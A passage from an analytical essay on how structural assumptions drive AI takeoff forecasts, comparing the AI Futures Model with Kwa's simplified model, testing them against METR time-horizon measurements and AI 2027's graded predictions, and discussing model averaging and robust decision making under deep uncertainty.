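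The coin toss also involves a judgement, because nobody knows the right probability for each equation. It is safer to show the results for each equation separately as well as for the mixture.

The other way to measure a mechanism's effect on the result is to remove it and run the model again. This is simple, but the modeller may have chosen the remaining parameters with that mechanism in mind, so they may need to change too.

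### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a good test case, because it has many parameters and several mechanisms that could each affect the result. The version released in December 2025 has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with the Automated Coder, which can replace all of a leading company's human programmers.
2. **Automating research judgement.** The modellers call this "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher.
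3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI improves AI without human researchers, until it is far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks and approaches some limit.

The same equations apply throughout. In simplified form they are

E = C·S

X = (w·K^ρ + (1 − w)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

S′ = T·X·S^(1 − β).

E is effective compute, the model's measure of AI capability. C is training compute and S is software efficiency. X is the pace of experiments, which depends on computing power K and coding labour L, with w setting their relative weight. T is research taste, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Both K and L already allow for diminishing returns. As E rises, AI takes over more of the coding, which raises L, and its research taste improves, which raises T.

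The time horizon enters the model at only one point. The modellers extend METR's trend until it reaches the horizon they think an Automated Coder needs, which for Lifland is about 125 years of work. This gives the level of effective compute at which coding is fully automated. They then draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do, making it pass through that level and their estimate of how much AI helps programmers today.

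Once AI does all the research, taste matters most. The model assumes that AI gains a constant number of human standard deviations of taste with each doubling of E, and that each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor. T is then proportional to E^m for some number m. With computing power and coding labour held fixed, the equation for S becomes

S′/S ∝ S^(m − β).

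This is the same threshold as in the simple model of a software intelligence explosion, with r = m/β. In the median case m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so r is 0.79. Each doubling of taste then takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, or about 20% longer, so taste alone does not produce an explosion in the median case, but it does in 38% of the simulations. No one has measured how fast research taste improves in AI, so the modellers estimated m from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other skills. If m were 27% higher, the median case would be at the threshold.

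### What moves the AI Futures Model's results

In the group's published sensitivity analysis, the date of the Automated Coder depends most on how superexponential the growth of time horizons is, but also heavily on the current doubling time and the horizon an Automated Coder needs. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how fast AI gains research taste. Several other parameters can also extend that period beyond six and a half years. One of them is how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour, for which the modellers' 90% range is 2 to 201 times the normal pace.

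The effect of removing superexponential growth depends on the model's other settings, so results from changing one parameter at a time need careful interpretation. Kwa reports that the growth parameter can move the predicted date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, with the later date for purely exponential growth. A reader who made the same change on the model's website got 2042. Kokotajlo, using his own settings for the other parameters, got 2034, five years later than his result with superexponential growth. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, in line with the recent trend, he got 2030.

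The mechanism therefore changes the result by anywhere from a few years to about two decades, depending on the other parameters. Kokotajlo also doubted that he should keep the same required horizon after switching to an exponential curve, because the switch changed what he took a time horizon to mean.

A parameter can also have a strong but indirect effect in a sensitivity analysis. One reader noticed that making time horizons grow more slowly lengthened the period from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than 4, even though time horizons play no direct part in that period. Another commenter suspected that the Automated Coder's later arrival was responsible, because computing power grows more slowly in later decades. To test this, the commenter raised the current doubling time instead, which delayed the Automated Coder to about the same date, around the start of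 2040. The period to superintelligence was again four years and two months, so the growth parameter affected the speed of takeoff mainly by changing when takeoff began.

The difference between this model and the one behind AI 2027 gives another measure of how much structure matters. With median parameters, the older model's superexponential version had a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model has one in December 2031. The modellers attribute the five years roughly as follows:

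| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Research needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |

Changes to the equations account for about three of the five years of delay. New measurements, which showed that time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the old parameters predicted, added only 0.6 years. The breakdown is approximate because the changes interact, so the delay from each one depends on the order in which the modellers make them.

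The modellers consider their full uncertainty to be wider than the range of dates in their simulations. With Lifland's parameters, the model's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030 and its 90th percentile was 2062. His own forecast at the time had a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. He chose later dates mainly to account for possible mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, which the model leaves out. This is a reasonable way to allow for structural uncertainty, but the size of the adjustment is a judgement that no sensitivity analysis of the model can check.

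### Kwa's simplified model

Kwa thought that the AI Futures Model was too sensitive to time horizons, which he considers too poorly defined to settle how superexponential their growth is. His February 2026 note for METR drops them. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, and he built and wrote it up in about 15 hours. The first section gave his main equation. The share of AI research that AI can do, f, follows

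ln(f / (1 − f)) = v·(ln(C·S) − ln H),

where H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks and v is the speed at which gains in capability turn into automation.

Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, that software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, and that 1/v was between 1.5 and 4.2. In the median simulation, AI does 99% of AI research in 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its earlier level by 2035.

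A hand calculation gives nearly the same date. With f starting at 37.5%, the left side of the equation has to rise from −0.51 to 4.60, an increase of 5.11. At the midpoint of Kwa's range, 1/v is 2.85, so the logarithm of effective compute has to rise by 5.11 × 2.85 = 14.6, a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At the starting growth rates, that logarithm rises by ln 5 + ln 2.6 = 2.57 a year, so the increase takes 5.7 years, until September 2031.

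The full simulation adds faster research from automation, diminishing returns, and slower growth in computing power and staff after 2029. Together these move the date by only about a year, so most of the forecast comes from today's growth rates and Kwa's guesses for f and v. At the same constant growth rates, his range for 1/v gives dates from early 2029 to mid 2034.

The result also depends on which value of f counts as nearly complete automation, a choice someone has to make because f never reaches 100% in this model. By the same calculation, AI does 90% of the research in early 2029 and 99.9% in early 2034. Slower growth after 2029 would delay the 99.9% date further.

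In his sensitivity analysis, Kwa plots the median date against each parameter while drawing the others at random, which is better than holding them fixed. The date depends most on 1/v and β. It hardly depends on how much labour matters relative to computing power, because labour and computing power both grow quickly. Even with β at 0.9, the median date is 2034. Kwa concludes that the date would fall after 2036 only if both β and 1/v were high. He draws these two parameters independently, so if they tend to be high together, his simulation underestimates the chance of late dates.

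### How robust the results are to simplification

Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications", and his argument is good for the approximate date. He removed superexponential growth, full automation and a separate role for research taste, which all tend to make the predicted date earlier, and still got 2032. If his other guesses are right, nearly complete automation of AI research in the early 2030s doesn't require any of the three.

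But Kwa replaced the time-horizon mechanism rather than only removing it. In the AI Futures Model, switching to exponential growth can delay the Automated Coder to the 2040s. Kwa's model avoids this delay because it starts from a direct guess about how much AI research AI can already do and how fast that share responds to better AI. The similar dates from these two ways of setting the starting point don't show that the date in the original model is insensitive to superexponential growth.

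Kwa argued in a later discussion that evidence on how much AI helps researchers already counts against dates in the late 2040s. If AI did at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the left side of his equation rose by at least 0.88 in that year, which suggests a steep curve. At that rate, automation would reach 99% in late 2031.

However, a line through two guesses is very sensitive to both. Kwa based the 37.5% on the AI Futures website's estimate that today's AI has the same effect as having 1.6 times as many programmers. One of the modellers replied that the figure should have been 1.8, which raises the share to 44% and brings the date forward to early 2030. If the figure is kept at 1.6 but AI was already doing 30% of the work at the start of 2025, the date becomes 2041. The modeller doubted that such measurements could yet narrow the forecast much, though he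 and Kwa agreed that they might be better than time horizons by the end of 2026.

The modeller also thought Kwa's simulation was implausibly confident about 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa said his overall view was less certain. That is consistent with the note, which doesn't put much weight on the exact dates. But the note also says that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or people deliberately slow it down. Kwa counts slower growth in computing power and staff around 2030, with no important new techniques, as a wall. The exception for a wall therefore covers many of the structural possibilities that would make the forecast wrong.

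The claim of robustness also doesn't extend to takeoff. Kwa's model leaves out the later effects of research taste, which determine whether the AI Futures Model produces an intelligence explosion. The 38% chance of an explosion from taste alone therefore remains untested.

### What the two models share

When two models agree, the agreement tests only the assumptions on which they differ.

| Assumption | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
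|---|---|---|
| How software improves | S′ proportional to S^(1 − β) | Same |
| Measure of AI capability | Effective compute | Same |
| Share of tasks automated | S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute | Same |
| Growth of computing power | The modellers' projection | Similar projection |
| Shortage of training data | Not represented | Not represented |
| AI speeding up chip production | Not represented | Not represented |
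| Maximum automation | All coding | Never quite all AI research |
| Superexponential time horizons | Possible | Not used |
| Research taste | Separate, and can exceed human level | Not separate |
| Substitution between labour and computing power | ρ = −0.15 | ρ = 0 |
| Substitution between tasks | Slight | None |

An error in any of the first six rows could make both models wrong in the same direction. For example, the S-shaped curve assumes that going from 90% to 99% automation takes about as much progress as going from 50% to 90%. If each step beyond 90% takes twice as much progress as the curve assumes, the hand calculation gives mid-2034 instead of late 2031, and the AI Futures Model would also give a later date. The models' numbers aren't independent either, because Kwa took many of his guesses from other forecasting models.

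Structural choices can interact in the same way as x₁ and x₂. Kwa says it hardly matters whether ρ is 0 or −0.15, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes by only a factor of 10 to 100 in his runs. In the equal-weight formula from the section on thresholds, a 10-fold rise in labour multiplies the pace of research by 3.2 if ρ is 0 and by 2.9 if it is −0.15. A 100-fold rise multiplies it by 10 and 6.8 respectively. But the AI Futures Model allows full automation of coding, so labour can grow much more. A million-fold rise multiplies the pace by 1,000 if ρ is 0 and by 46 if it is −0.15. Testing the choice of ρ only in Kwa's model would therefore understate its effect in models where labour grows more.

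### The case for a detailed model

The AI Futures Project has several reasons for keeping a model with 33 parameters. A simple extrapolation of time horizons leaves out AI's help with research and slower growth in investment, both of which the group thinks could change the trend. Modelling timelines and takeoff together also shows how they are connected, such as how a later start affects takeoff speed. The modellers argue that writing down every important factor lets readers inspect their reasoning and change the guesses they disagree with, and helps identify which arguments matter most. They say they don't trust the model completely, and Kokotajlo trusts it less on takeoff than on timelines.

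Kwa calls the detailed approach admirable and somewhat necessary, but warns that complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions, easier to overfit and harder to understand. A reader also has to trust whoever chose all 33 values. Halstead, one of the modellers, replied that a few parameters matter much more than the rest, and that the five main sliders on the website control the most important ones.

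The detailed model is better for finding out which mechanisms matter, because users can switch some of them off and leave the others running. A simple model makes it easier to see which guesses produce the answer, as the hand calculation does for Kwa's model. The detailed model also runs fast enough to be tested much more thoroughly. Treating the last five rows of the table as switches would give it 38 inputs, and a Morris screening with ten starting points would take 390 runs. At about a second per run on the website, the analysis would take less than ten minutes once someone had programmed the switches.

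## Testing a model against what happened

Varying a model's inputs and equations shows what its answer depends on, but not whether the answer is right, because every version might be wrong in the same way. Checking whether it is right requires comparing the model's output with real events. Some of these tests are harder to pass than others, and a model with badly wrong equations can pass the easy ones.

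### Four tests, from weak to strong

The weakest test of a model is whether it matches the data the modeller fitted it to. A poor match can rule out a curve. METR compared three curves for the time horizons of AIs released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A good match is weaker evidence for a curve, because the modeller chose the parameters to produce it. titotal showed that curves that fit equally well can give completely different forecasts.

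A back-test starts the model at a past date, using only what people knew then, and compares its output with what followed. It runs all the equations together, so it can expose a mechanism that contradicts history even when each parameter looks reasonable. For example, titotal found the bug in the AI 2027 model's research speed-up by running the formula backwards. But modellers already know what happened, so they can unknowingly choose equations or a starting date that give the right answer.

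Setting some data aside gives better protection. The modeller fits the model to the rest and then predicts the missing part, which exposes models with so many free parameters that they fit the noise. METR (2026) tested its success curves this way, leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time. METR's usual method estimates a separate slope for each AI, but a version with one shared slope predicted the missing results better, so the extra slopes added more noise than information. Fithian found the same on 11 of 12 accuracy measures, and improved the predictions further by letting difficulty for AI rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans.

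The errors this test can find depend on which data the modeller holds out. METR and Fithian held out tasks, and their curves don't use release dates, so their results support a way of measuring horizons but not any claim about how horizons grow. To test a growth curve, a modeller has to hold out the newest AIs.

The strongest test is a forecast registered before the event, with a number, a date and a rule for deciding the outcome, because nobody can adjust it afterwards. It can also expose the effect of things the model leaves out, such as a new training method. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The earlier trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised this to a median of 24 in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, she already thought her forecast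 was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

Even a registered forecast tests only the parts of a model that affect the outcome before the deadline. Cotra's forecast could show within a year that a growth rate was wrong, but it could hardly distinguish exponential growth from slightly superexponential growth.

### METR's measurements since 2025

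METR's newer results let us test growth curves on AIs that did not exist when people drew the curves. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 and extends it by hand along three curves.

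| Curve from April 2025 | April 2026 | April 2027 | April 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 207 days (METR's long-run trend) | 6 hours | 21 hours | 70 hours |
| Doubles every 135 days | 11 hours | 74 hours | 490 hours |
| First doubling 135 days, each later one 10% shorter | 14 hours | 280 hours | 86,000 hours |

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. An early version had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The long-run trend predicted 6 hours, which is below that interval, while the predictions from both faster curves are inside it. The two faster curves will stay hard to tell apart for another year, because their predictions for April 2027 differ by a factor of about four and the interval for Mythos spans a factor of six.

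The measurements also count against the fastest extrapolations from 2025. In titotal's version of the AI 2027 superexponential curve, the 80% horizon reaches about 250 hours by mid 2026. The top of the interval for Mythos's 50% horizon is only 55 hours, and an AI's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. The data therefore favour the middle of the range of 2025 extrapolations, with growth clearly faster than the long-run trend but slower than the most aggressive curves.

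The data don't settle whether growth is exponential or superexponential. The doubling time fell by 27% between 2024 and 2025. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the doubling time would fall by 19 to 27% in a year with two or three doublings. A single switch to a faster exponential around 2024 would also explain the change.

The intervals are wide mainly because METR had few long tasks. Metavert counts only five tasks of 16 hours or more among the 228. The time people take on the tasks is also uncertain, and for 29% of tasks METR used an expert's estimate because it had no valid measurement. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimate was first about 14.5 hours, fell to 12 when METR corrected a fitting mistake, and would fall to about 7 without the public tasks.

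In November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take people through the whole calculation, which made the intervals 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, though the doubling time hardly changed. No one has tested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth.

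METR has since changed its tests again, and in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published results that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that AI is weaker on tasks that need judgement than on coding. In one test, AIs designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none useful.

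Continued exponential growth is evidence against the curves that level off. Slightly superexponential growth remains possible, because it looks exponential over a year or two. AI's weakness in judgement matters more for takeoff models, which often use one measure of capability to predict both how much coding AI can do and how well it chooses research directions.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario contains many predictions with numbers and dates, and its authors have graded them twice. They score each prediction as a pace relative to the scenario. If the scenario reaches some level in four months and the real world takes eight, the pace is 50%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts the overall pace at about 65%.

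| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Central run of the model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The 65% comes from averaging over categories. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%. One category also scored badly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of the scenario, not because progress was slow. As a result, the real speed-up in late 2025 had only reached their original figure for the start.

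In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to roughly 70 to 90%. More data had come in, but the group had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid 2025, where progress had been slow. Part of the increase may therefore come from the change in which predictions were counted.

The time horizon result shows why a registered forecast has to name the exact model run. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called it strong evidence against the superexponential model, because the AI 2027 graph reached four hours by the end of the year. But that graph did not come from the model. Horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace the graph predicted, but they were slightly ahead of a central run of the actual model.

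Grading by pace also assumes that the world is following the scenario's path at a different speed. On that assumption, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. But the scenario's most important claim is that progress accelerates sharply during 2027 because AI takes over AI research, and no grade for 2025 or 2026 can test that.

Some of the scenario's predictions for mid 2026 were wrong in ways that a slower timeline wouldn't obviously correct. It predicted that the Chinese government would be merging the country's AI projects and that the leading American company would be secure against skilled criminal hackers. The AI Futures Project sees no sign of the merger and doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI is that secure. The scenario's predicted gap of about six months between the best American and Chinese systems was close to the measured gap of seven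 months.

### How the forecasts changed during 2026

The same group revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. Each revision mixed new data with new judgements or equations.

| Revision | Result | New data | Changed judgement or structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid 2028 | Measurements of new AIs | Required time horizon cut from three years to one |
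| August | Slightly earlier dates | Staff surveys, company revenue | Two new ways to set the Automated Coder's level, and a simulated training run |
| November | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic | Same main equations, restricted to runs that match the estimate |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved the median by about a year and a half. Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removed about 1.6 doublings, which take about seven months at 131 days each. The lower requirement therefore explains at most about two-fifths of the change if doublings don't slow down. The rest came mostly from new measurements and Kokotajlo's reading of them.

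In August most of the changes were structural, but the dates barely moved. Besides time horizons, Lifland and colleagues now used company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. In the simplest version of the speed-up method, the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for the Automated Coder. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

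In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, and the group calculated a doubling time of 3.6 months after allowing for a constant bias in such reports. Using both figures brings the date forward to about June 2027. Kokotajlo discounted the surveys, which is reasonable because people probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this choice makes the date 11 months later.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people guessed the parameters and all three methods use the same equations for the growth of effective compute. The group also clarified the question in August, and its forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the earlier forecasts may have allowed for slowdowns, so anyone scoring the whole series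 needs to account for the difference.

### The November surprise

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led to the largest revision. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI.

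In August, even the version of their model with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. If METR is right, a registered forecast failed within three months on the mechanism that matters most in the model.

The estimate is uncertain. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution to the acceleration would be a speed-up by a factor of only about 1.2, which would be much less surprising.

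Lifland and colleagues made the new forecast by keeping their existing model and selecting the simulated runs with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028. Most of the revision therefore came from one new measurement, but the exact date depends on how a modeller adjusts the forecast after an unexpected result.

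Selecting runs assumes that the surprise came from wrong parameters, so it doesn't help much if the equations are wrong. The surviving runs may be ones in which an extreme parameter happens to make up for a missing mechanism, and there is no reason to expect those runs to stay accurate. Lifland and colleagues considered whether changes to the parameters or the equations could explain the surprise, but reached no strong conclusion.

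### When the important mechanism has barely operated

A model can match the past because the part most likely to be wrong has not yet had much effect. This is why Kwa, in his note for METR, thought a back-test of his model was probably not feasible. His equation multiplies the pace of research by (1/(1 − f))^α, where f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. At the midpoints of his ranges, α is about 0.21, which gives these speed-ups:

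| Share of research tasks AI can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 20% (the model's value for early 2025) | 1.05 |
| 37.5% (his central guess for January 2026) | 1.10 |
| 56% (the model's value for November 2026) | 1.19 |
| 99% | 2.6 |

A back-test ending in early 2025 would have to detect an effect of about 5%. Estimates of software progress are much less precise than that, so Kwa's model would do about equally well with a different automation curve or with no automation.

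METR's estimate from November allows a first direct check. At Kwa's midpoints, AI should have been speeding up research by about 1.2 times, but METR's estimate is 1.7. To reach 1.7 with the same α, AI would already have to do 92% of research tasks, and the model reaches that level by November only near the fast end of Kwa's ranges. If 1.7 is correct, either automation has gone much faster than Kwa guessed or each automated task helps more than his equation allows. If the true figure is at the bottom of METR's range, his midpoint is almost exactly right. The measurement isn't yet precise enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

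Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion into stages and considers what the same evidence implies for each. Better AI has added research labour faster than he expected. The extra labour has also sped up research without running into a shortage of computing power, which he thinks rules out the strongest bottleneck views. But a shortage could still appear later, and some of the recent progress may depend on algorithms that work only in ever larger training runs. He therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will accelerate after that.

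A 1.7-fold speed-up in research is weak evidence about a later shortage. In the formula from the section on thresholds, with computing power fixed, each value of ρ requires a different increase in labour to produce that speed-up.

| ρ | Labour needed for a speed-up of 1.7 | Speed-up with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 times | No limit |
| −0.15 | 3.0 times | 102 |
| −0.4 | 3.3 times | 5.7 |
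| −1 | 5.7 times | 2 |

Distinguishing the top three rows would require measuring AI's labour contribution to within about 10%, which staff surveys cannot do. In this formula, even a ρ of −1 cannot be ruled out unless AI's own contribution has passed 2. The early phase has shown that AI can speed up AI research, but not where the speed-up stops.

The same problem affects EleutherAI's two-pool model, which predicts that misbehaviour will curve upward only once AI does more of the work of building AI.

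### Comparing many forecasters

One group's record can't show whether its method was good or its guesses were lucky. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd found that events these leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

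This is useful evidence against dismissing fast forecasts, but it covers a single period. When progress is fast, anyone who always predicts fast progress will score well, whatever their reasons. Forecasters also erred in opposite directions on different quantities. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey in which forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%, but underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

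Epidemiologists make such comparisons more systematically. In the United States, research teams have submitted forecasts of seasonal flu in a common format since the 2010s, and in 2020 the COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting weekly forecasts of cases and deaths. Every team predicted the same quantities for the same dates and gave probabilities as well as a central estimate. The organisers compared the teams with each other and with a simple baseline that assumed little change.

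Many detailed models did no better than the baseline. A combination of all the forecasts was more reliable than almost any single model, although accuracy fell quickly beyond a few weeks and forecasts often missed turning points. Combining forecasts works best when the models make different mistakes, so it would help less with takeoff models that share the same equations for software progress.

Forecasters also need a scoring rule that rewards both accuracy and precision. A common one applies to an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − a:

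score = width of the interval + (2/a) × distance by which the outcome missed it

Lower scores are better. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours should contain the outcome 60% of the time, so a is 0.4. If the horizon at the end of the year is 30 hours, her score is 25. If it is 60 hours, her score is 25 + 5 × 20 = 125. A forecaster who gave a wider range of 10 to 100 hours would score 90 in both cases.

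An equivalent for AI would need frequent outcomes. Epidemic forecasters could score thousands of predictions in a year, while AI forecasters get a handful of leading AI models and mostly predict milestones years away. Teams could instead forecast several quantities every few months, such as time horizons, research staff, computing power and the speed-up from AI. These intermediate forecasts matter because a forecasting model can get a date right when two of its errors cancel. If it predicts too little speed-up and too much growth in computing power, only the separate forecasts will show the errors.

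Each team would also have to archive its code and parameters before the outcomes are known, and someone outside the teams should do the scoring. A simple extrapolation of the exponential trend would make a good baseline, since a complicated model ought to beat it. The organisers would need to keep a fixed set of tasks alongside any new set, or agree in advance how to convert results between them. Otherwise a forecast like Cotra's could succeed or fail because METR changed its tests. The outcomes also have to be public, which is difficult when the best evidence about AI's effect on research belongs to the companies doing that research.

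## Deciding how much weight to give a result that depends on structure

Suppose the checks show that a conclusion follows from the equations, and that nobody can determine from the available data whether the equations are right. Someone who has to use the model can reject the conclusion, defend the equations on other grounds, average several models, report a range, or look for an action that works well whichever model is right.

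### Rejecting or defending the equations

A result deserves no weight when it depends on something nobody would defend. In Davidson's takeoff model, for example, making the hardest tasks harder to automate made the investment boom happen earlier, purely because of some exponents in the code. But rejecting such a result should only return readers to what they believed before they saw the model. Assuming steady growth after rejecting a superexponential curve replaces one structural assumption with another.

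A defence of the equations has to come from outside the model, for example from a mechanism observed elsewhere. It helps to ask whether the modeller would have accepted the same equation if it had given the opposite answer. The defence may support only part of the result. For example, the argument that a superhuman AI would have an infinite time horizon supports a curve that reaches infinity at some point, but not any particular date.

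### Averaging, and reporting a range

Several structures often survive this test. Jackson and colleagues favour keeping many models and combining them, as weather forecasters and epidemiologists do. A common method is Bayesian model averaging, in which

weight of a model ∝ prior probability × probability of the observed data under that model.

The combined forecast is the weighted average of the separate ones. In weather forecasting, this has given well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw collection of models.

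Weather forecasters see the outcome the next day, so they soon learn which models deserve more weight. If two AI risk models fit the data equally well, the data don't change their relative weights, which stay at whatever the analyst first believed. The exponential and superexponential curves in the first section nearly matched for three years, then reached 2,600 and 170,000 after ten. With equal weights, the average is about 86,000, which is far from both curves. Giving the superexponential curve a weight of 10% lowers the average to about 19,000, so the average mostly reflects the analyst's prior.

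Shared assumptions cause a separate problem. Suppose n models have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of c. The variance of the average, as a fraction of one model's variance, is

1/n + (1 − 1/n)·c.

Averaging ten independent models cuts the typical error by 68%. If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.8, averaging cuts the error by only 9%, and the ten models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Takeoff models that use the same equation for software progress could easily have errors this correlated. An analyst can at least weight families of models first and then divide each family's weight among its members, so that an idea doesn't gain weight just by having nine versions instead of one.

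Reporting a separate result for each structure avoids the need for weights and lets readers see which assumption leads to which date. However, readers may mistake the ends of the range for limits, when the range covers only the structures that somebody thought to model. Jackson and colleagues warn that many risk models may in effect give lower bounds, because they include only some of the ways harm could happen. A range from 2028 to never also gives little guidance on what to do.

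Models that give different estimates of the size of a risk may still rank the possible responses in the same order. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on the ranking may matter more for decisions than accurate estimates do.

### Choosing an action that works under every structure

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents robust decision making as an alternative to planning around a single best-estimate future. Analysts run each proposed policy through many simulated futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, change it to deal with those conditions, and run it again. The improved policies usually include a first step, a sign to watch for, and a planned response if the sign appears.

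RAND researchers used an early version to compare carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. They generated 1,611 futures that all matched the economic history of 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of this century. The analysis favoured combining taxes and subsidies, even though nobody could say which future was right.

Such studies often measure regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy for that future. In the example below, AI progress stays gradual under one structure, and a software intelligence explosion occurs under the other. The scores are invented, and higher is better. "Prepare" means building the ability to slow AI development and using it only if measurements show AI research speeding up sharply.

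| Policy | Score, gradual | Score, explosion | Regret, gradual | Regret, explosion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Prepare | 90 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow down now | 50 | 80 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Preparing is never the best policy in hindsight, but its regret is small whether or not an explosion happens. It also has the highest average score for any probability of an explosion between 17% and 80%, so two people who put that probability at 20% and 75% should choose the same policy even though they disagree strongly about the model.

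The agreement ends if an explosion would move too fast for the planned response to work. If preparing scores 25 instead of 70 in an explosion, for example, it never has the highest average score. Carrying on is best if the probability of an explosion is below 45%, and slowing down now is best if it is above. The choice then depends on which structure is right, so evidence about that is worth gathering. The most useful evidence might be about how much warning people would get.

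The method has weaknesses. Someone has to judge the scores, and a policy can look robust only because nobody included the structure in which it fails. The choice can also depend on which policies are compared. In the second version of the example, slowing down now has the smallest maximum regret, at 50. Adding a fourth policy, "speed up", with scores of 120 and 0, raises the maximum regret of slowing down to 70. Preparing then becomes the choice, with a maximum regret of 55, even though the new policy's own maximum regret, 80, is the highest of the four. Some analysts instead count the futures in which a policy does well, but this gives every simulated future equal weight, which amounts to assigning probabilities without saying so.

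*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes applying these tools to AI by generating thousands of scenarios instead of preparing in detail for the one to three most likely. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, also wants experts to develop policies with decision-makers and the public. That would help with the scores, which depend on people's values as well as on what happens.

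### Jones on growth and extinction

Assumptions about values can change a conclusion as much as assumptions about technology can. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. The answer depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

In his simple model, AI raises consumption by g = 10% for each year that people use it, and each year of use brings a small probability δ of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as

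v(c) < g/δ,

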